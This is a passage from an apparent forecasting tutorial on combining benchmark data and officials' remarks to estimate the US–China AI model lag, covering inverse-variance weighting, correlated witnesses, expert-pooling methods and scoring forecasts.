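If we use the midpoint of each range, the reports run from 2.5 to 7.5 months before conversion and from 4.1 to 5.8 months after it, so conversion removes about two thirds of the disagreement. The corrections are rough, but using the unconverted figures would mean assuming that all four men were talking about the Progress Index.

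Converting a score gap into months requires the current rate of progress. Epoch AI puts the average gap between open-weight and closed models in 2026 at 8 points, and reports in a separate analysis that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Dividing the gap by that rate gives 6.9 months, but Epoch measured the same gap at four months. The leaders were probably gaining about 24 points a year in 2026, so using the older rate makes China look almost three months further behind.

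If a speaker has a record, the forecaster can use it to measure their bias. Moonshot claimed that K3 was comparable to the best American models, and its own tests showed K3.1 Pro approximately level with them. On the index, K3 was 84 days behind and K3.1 Pro was 52. If Moonshot says its next model is level with the best American ones, the natural correction is to assume it is about 68 days behind, the average of those two gaps, though two cases are weak evidence.

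A Moonshot claim at least comes with test results. Researchers can compare models tested on different benchmarks, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does by estimating every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty on one scale. They can't do this with an official's remark, because it isn't tied to any test.

### Weight by precision

The standard way to combine independent estimates is to weight each by one over its variance, where the variance is the standard deviation squared:

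combined estimate = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …), with w = 1 / SD²

The combined estimate has a standard deviation of 1 / √(w₁ + w₂ + …).

Suppose that the only testimony is one official who says six months, already converted, with a standard deviation of 2.5. The public estimate of the typical lag, 3.9 months with a standard deviation of 1, gets a weight of 1. The official gets 1/6.25 = 0.16. The result is

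(3.9 + 0.16 × 6) / 1.16 ≈ 4.2 months.

The official's report moved the estimate by about a third of a month. Each report's weight is inversely proportional to the square of its standard deviation, so a report with twice the standard deviation gets a quarter of the weight.

### Count overlapping reports

Now suppose five officials say six months. If their errors were independent, their weights would add up to 0.8 and the combined estimate would be 4.8 months. But if all five read the same briefing, they mostly share the same error.

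Each official's error has a part that all of them share, such as a mistake in the briefing, and a part that is the official's own. The correlation ρ is the shared part's fraction of the variance. Averaging more reports shrinks only the individual part, so n reports are worth

effective number of witnesses = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

For five reports with a correlation of 0.8, this is 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.8) ≈ 1.2. Their combined weight is then 1.2 × 0.16 ≈ 0.19, and the estimate is 4.2 months, the same to one decimal place as with a single official. Adding more officials hardly helps, because at this correlation even a thousand count as no more than 1/0.8 = 1.25 independent witnesses.

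| Five officials who each say six months | Standard deviation of their average | 80% range from their reports alone |
|---|---|---|
| Errors independent | 1.1 months | 4.6 to 7.4 |
| Errors correlated at 0.8 | 2.3 months | 3.1 to 8.9 |

A forecaster who missed the overlap would state a range half as wide as the evidence allows.

A correlation this high is not far-fetched. In June 1961 the American agencies' errors in forecasting Soviet missiles for mid-1963, on the logarithmic scale, were 0.3, 0.7, 1.1 and 1.6. They had an average of about 0.9 in common and scattered around it by about 0.6. That suggests a correlation of roughly

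0.9² / (0.9² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.7,

which makes the four positions worth about 1.3 witnesses. One outcome can't fix the number, but it shows that agencies can disagree loudly and still share most of their error.

Speakers rarely say where their figures come from, so the forecaster has to look for clues. The Harvard Crimson reports Sullivan's claim that China produces only about 4 percent as many chips as Nvidia. Analysts at the Council on Foreign Relations had also got 4 percent when they calculated Huawei's computing power. The match may be a coincidence, but a forecaster who has already used the council's figure should not count Sullivan's as support for it.

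### The finished forecast

The reports from Hassabis, Sacks and Sullivan average 5.1 months after conversion. The three men probably follow many of the same tests, and any error in the 7/9 correction would affect all of them. With a correlation of 0.8 they are worth 3 / 2.6 ≈ 1.15 witnesses, so together they get a weight of 0.18. Zhang speaks from China, with other colleagues and other interests, and gets 0.16 as a separate witness. The typical lag is then

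(3.9 × 1 + 5.1 × 0.18 + 4.1 × 0.16) / 1.34 ≈ 4.1 months,

with a standard deviation of 0.86. The 2.0 months of uncertainty about June 1 itself still applies, so the total is √(0.86² + 2.0²) ≈ 2.2.

| Method | Forecast | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Public data alone | 3.9 months | 1.0 to 6.8 |
| The four reports as given, averaged as if independent | 5.5 | 3.9 to 7.1 |
| Public data and converted reports, as if independent | 4.3 | 1.5 to 7.0 |
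| Public data and converted reports, allowing for overlap | 4.1 | 1.3 to 6.9 |

The testimony moved the forecast by 0.2 months and barely narrowed its range. This small change is reasonable because the four men described the present, which the index already measures, and nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about what companies will release by June. Simply averaging the quotations would give a forecast 1.4 months higher, with a range little more than half as wide.

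### Other ways to pool

Inverse-variance weighting depends on the standard deviations, which the forecaster here partly guessed. A simple average doesn't need them. Its squared error equals the average squared error of the individual reports minus the variance among them, so it can never exceed that average. Suppose the lag turns out to be 4 months. The reports as given, 6, 7.5, 6 and 2.5, have an average squared error of 5.6, while their mean of 5.5 has a squared error of 2.25. Averaging helps most when reports err in opposite directions, and it does not reduce an error that all of them share.

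The median is safer when one report might be wildly off, such as a commentator's guess of five years. But repetition can distort it. If four officials repeat one briefing and three outsiders have separate evidence, the median will be at or near the briefing's figure, even if all three outsiders disagree.

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that weights experts by how well they answer test questions. The organizer knows the answers or soon will, and each expert gives a median and a range that should contain the truth 90 percent of the time. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by luck. With ten questions and true answers split evenly above and below the medians, an expert whose ranges miss two answers scores about 0.83, one who misses four scores 0.10, and one who misses six scores 0.002. The method multiplies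 the calibration score by a score for the narrowness of the ranges to get the expert's weight, and usually drops experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff.

Cooke's approach suits testimony about AI because it gives no extra weight to rank or confidence. However, it is hard to get a minister or chief executive to take the test. The weights can also be unstable, since in the example two answers out of ten change the score eightfold. A forecaster who runs a panel of analysts can use the method by asking them to predict, for example, next month's best Chinese score on the index. For public figures, the nearest substitute is any dated forecasts they have made.

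To pool probabilities in log-odds, the forecaster averages the logarithms of the odds, p / (1 − p), and converts the result back to a probability. If one person gives 50 percent and another 98, the simple average is 74 percent and the log-odds pool is 88. The argument for the higher figure is that someone who says 98 percent usually has strong evidence. But some people say 98 percent about everything, and anyone who says 100 percent makes the pool 100 percent.

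Extremizing goes further and pushes the pooled probability away from where everyone started. Suppose that five officials each began at 50 percent that the lag would be under six months, and that each has evidence that moved them to 70. If the five pieces of evidence are independent, the right answer is not 70 percent. The odds multiply, giving (7/3)⁵ ≈ 69 to 1, or 99 percent. If the evidence has a correlation of 0.8, the exponent is the effective number of witnesses:

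(7/3)^1.19 ≈ 2.7 to 1, or 73 percent.

Extremizing, or moving an average forecast closer to 0 or 100 percent, makes sense when the forecasters know different things, and the more their knowledge differs, the larger the adjustment should be. The forecasting contest's winning team could extremize because its volunteers had done separate research. When officials share a briefing, a forecaster should barely adjust their average.

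For a question about a lag in months, inverse-variance weighting is the best default if the forecaster can justify the spreads. If not, a simple average of the converted reports is nearly as good, provided each group of overlapping speakers is counted once. In the worked case, the four converted reports have a mean of 4.8 and a median of 4.7, so choosing between mean and median matters much less than the conversion did.

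### When one insider should outweigh the data

An insider can contribute most by knowing about something the index has not scored yet. Suppose that in April 2027 a Moonshot engineer tells the forecaster that the company will start selling a new model in May, and that on the index's tests it equals a model an American company launched on March 1. If that is right, the lag on June 1 can't exceed three months. The worked forecast gave a lag that short a 31 percent chance. If the forecaster thinks the engineer is 80 percent likely to be right, and otherwise keeps the old estimate, the chance becomes

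0.8 + 0.2 × 0.31 ≈ 86 percent.

One engineer has moved the forecast by 55 points, while Hassabis, Sacks, Sullivan and Zhang together moved it by a fraction of a month.

Direct knowledge of chip output matters much less for this question, because companies will train most of the models on sale by June 2027 on chips they already have. For a question about 2029, a factory manager's chip count could deserve more weight than any index, since today's scores are a poor guide to how many chips Huawei will make.

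A statement that goes against the speaker's interest deserves a smaller standard deviation, as the interested-adviser model implies. Sacks put America's lead at three to six months in June 2025 and at six to nine months a year later, while still arguing that overregulation could make America lose the race. A close race helps that argument, so he had no obvious reason to raise his estimate. The increase is better evidence than either number, though a forecaster should check whether he based the new estimate on the Commerce Department's figure of eight months, published a month earlier.

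An insider with a good record on the same kind of question can also deserve more weight than the data. If someone's dated estimates of the typical lag on this index had missed by about half a month, their weight would be 1/0.5² = 4, four times the baseline's. No public figure has yet shown such a record.

Testimony should barely move the forecast when it includes no number, when the forecaster could have predicted it from the speaker's job, or when it describes a model that the index has already scored. Moonshot's claim that K3 matched the best American models was predictable from the company that made K3, and the index scored the model within days.

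### Common errors

It is easy to mistake repetition for confirmation in news coverage. In May 2026, Axios reported the Commerce Department's eight-month estimate alongside Treasury Secretary Bessent's statement that the US held the lead. A reader who had also seen the department's own page might think that three sources agreed, but Axios was repeating the department's measurement, and Bessent is an official of the same government. A forecaster is probably making this mistake if their range narrows as articles accumulate but nobody has run a new test.

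An average of different measures doesn't measure anything. In July 2026 Kimi K3 was 44 points behind the top American models on the hacking tests that Shen reported, and about three months behind on the Progress Index. Averaging points with months gives a number with no unit. The error is harder to see when both gaps are in months, such as eight on private tests and two on a public index. A forecaster can catch it by asking which published table would show the combined figure.

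Some forecasters discard the report that disagrees because it looks like noise. In June 1961 the midpoints of the four positions on Soviet launchers in mid-1963 averaged 313. Dropping the Army and Navy's 150 would have raised the average to 367, further from the actual number of about 110. The dissenter is often the only one with a separate source or a different assumption, so their errors are the least correlated with everyone else's. For that reason, the worked forecast gives Zhang almost as much weight as Hassabis, Sacks and Sullivan together. A written forecast shows the mistake of discarding dissent when it gives the consensus without saying who dissented or why.

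Estimates also go out of date while people are still using them. Tuquero, writing in January 2026, still had to rely partly on Sacks's figure from the previous June. When Sullivan spoke on October 5, Kimi K3 had been on sale for 81 days and a lag of five to six months on the index was plausible. Eighteen days later, K3.1 Pro cut the lag to under two months. A sign of this problem is a forecast that predates the latest strong release from either country. An estimate can also go out of date without a new release, as Raschka's 64 days had become 93 by December 3.

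A related mistake is to report today's lag as the forecast for June. The lag in early December was about three months, shorter than the typical lag of closer to four, because K3.1 Pro was still fairly new.

### Record and score the forecast

A useful record has enough detail for a stranger to settle the question. For the worked case it would contain:

- The question, the index and its version, and the rule that models count from first sale.
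- What happens if Artificial Analysis stops updating version 1. For example, the last published scores on or before June 1 could settle it.
- The date of the forecast, December 5, 2026, and the latest models it takes into account.
- The forecast: 4.1 months, with an 80 percent range from 1.3 to 6.9.
- Two probabilities taken from it: 31 percent that the lag is under three months and 81 percent that it is under six.
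- The estimate from public data alone, with its own probabilities, 34 and 83 percent.
- Each report as the speaker gave it, the corrected figure, and the reason for the correction.

The forecaster should add a new dated estimate after each strong release instead of overwriting the old one. By May 1 the question will be much simpler, because the answer will depend mostly on whether a stronger Chinese model appears in May. With a release every 99 days or so, the chance of that is about 30 percent. If the lag on May 1 is two months and no stronger model appears, the lag on June 1 will be three months.

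The Brier score works for the two stated probabilities. If the lag turns out to be 4.5 months, it was not under three but was under six, and the score is

(0.31² + 0.19²) / 2 ≈ 0.066.

The public data alone would score about 0.072, so the testimony would have helped slightly. If the lag turns out to be 2.5 months, the final forecast would score 0.26 and the public data 0.23, so the testimony would have made the forecast worse. A forecaster can't tell from one question whether listening to insiders improves forecasts, but can find out by keeping both numbers for several dozen questions.

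The forecaster should also score the corrected reports. If the figures multiplied by 7/9 are still consistently too high, the forecaster should lower that factor. If one speaker's figures are consistently closer than the others', the forecaster should reduce that speaker's standard deviation, which would leave less guesswork in the next forecast.
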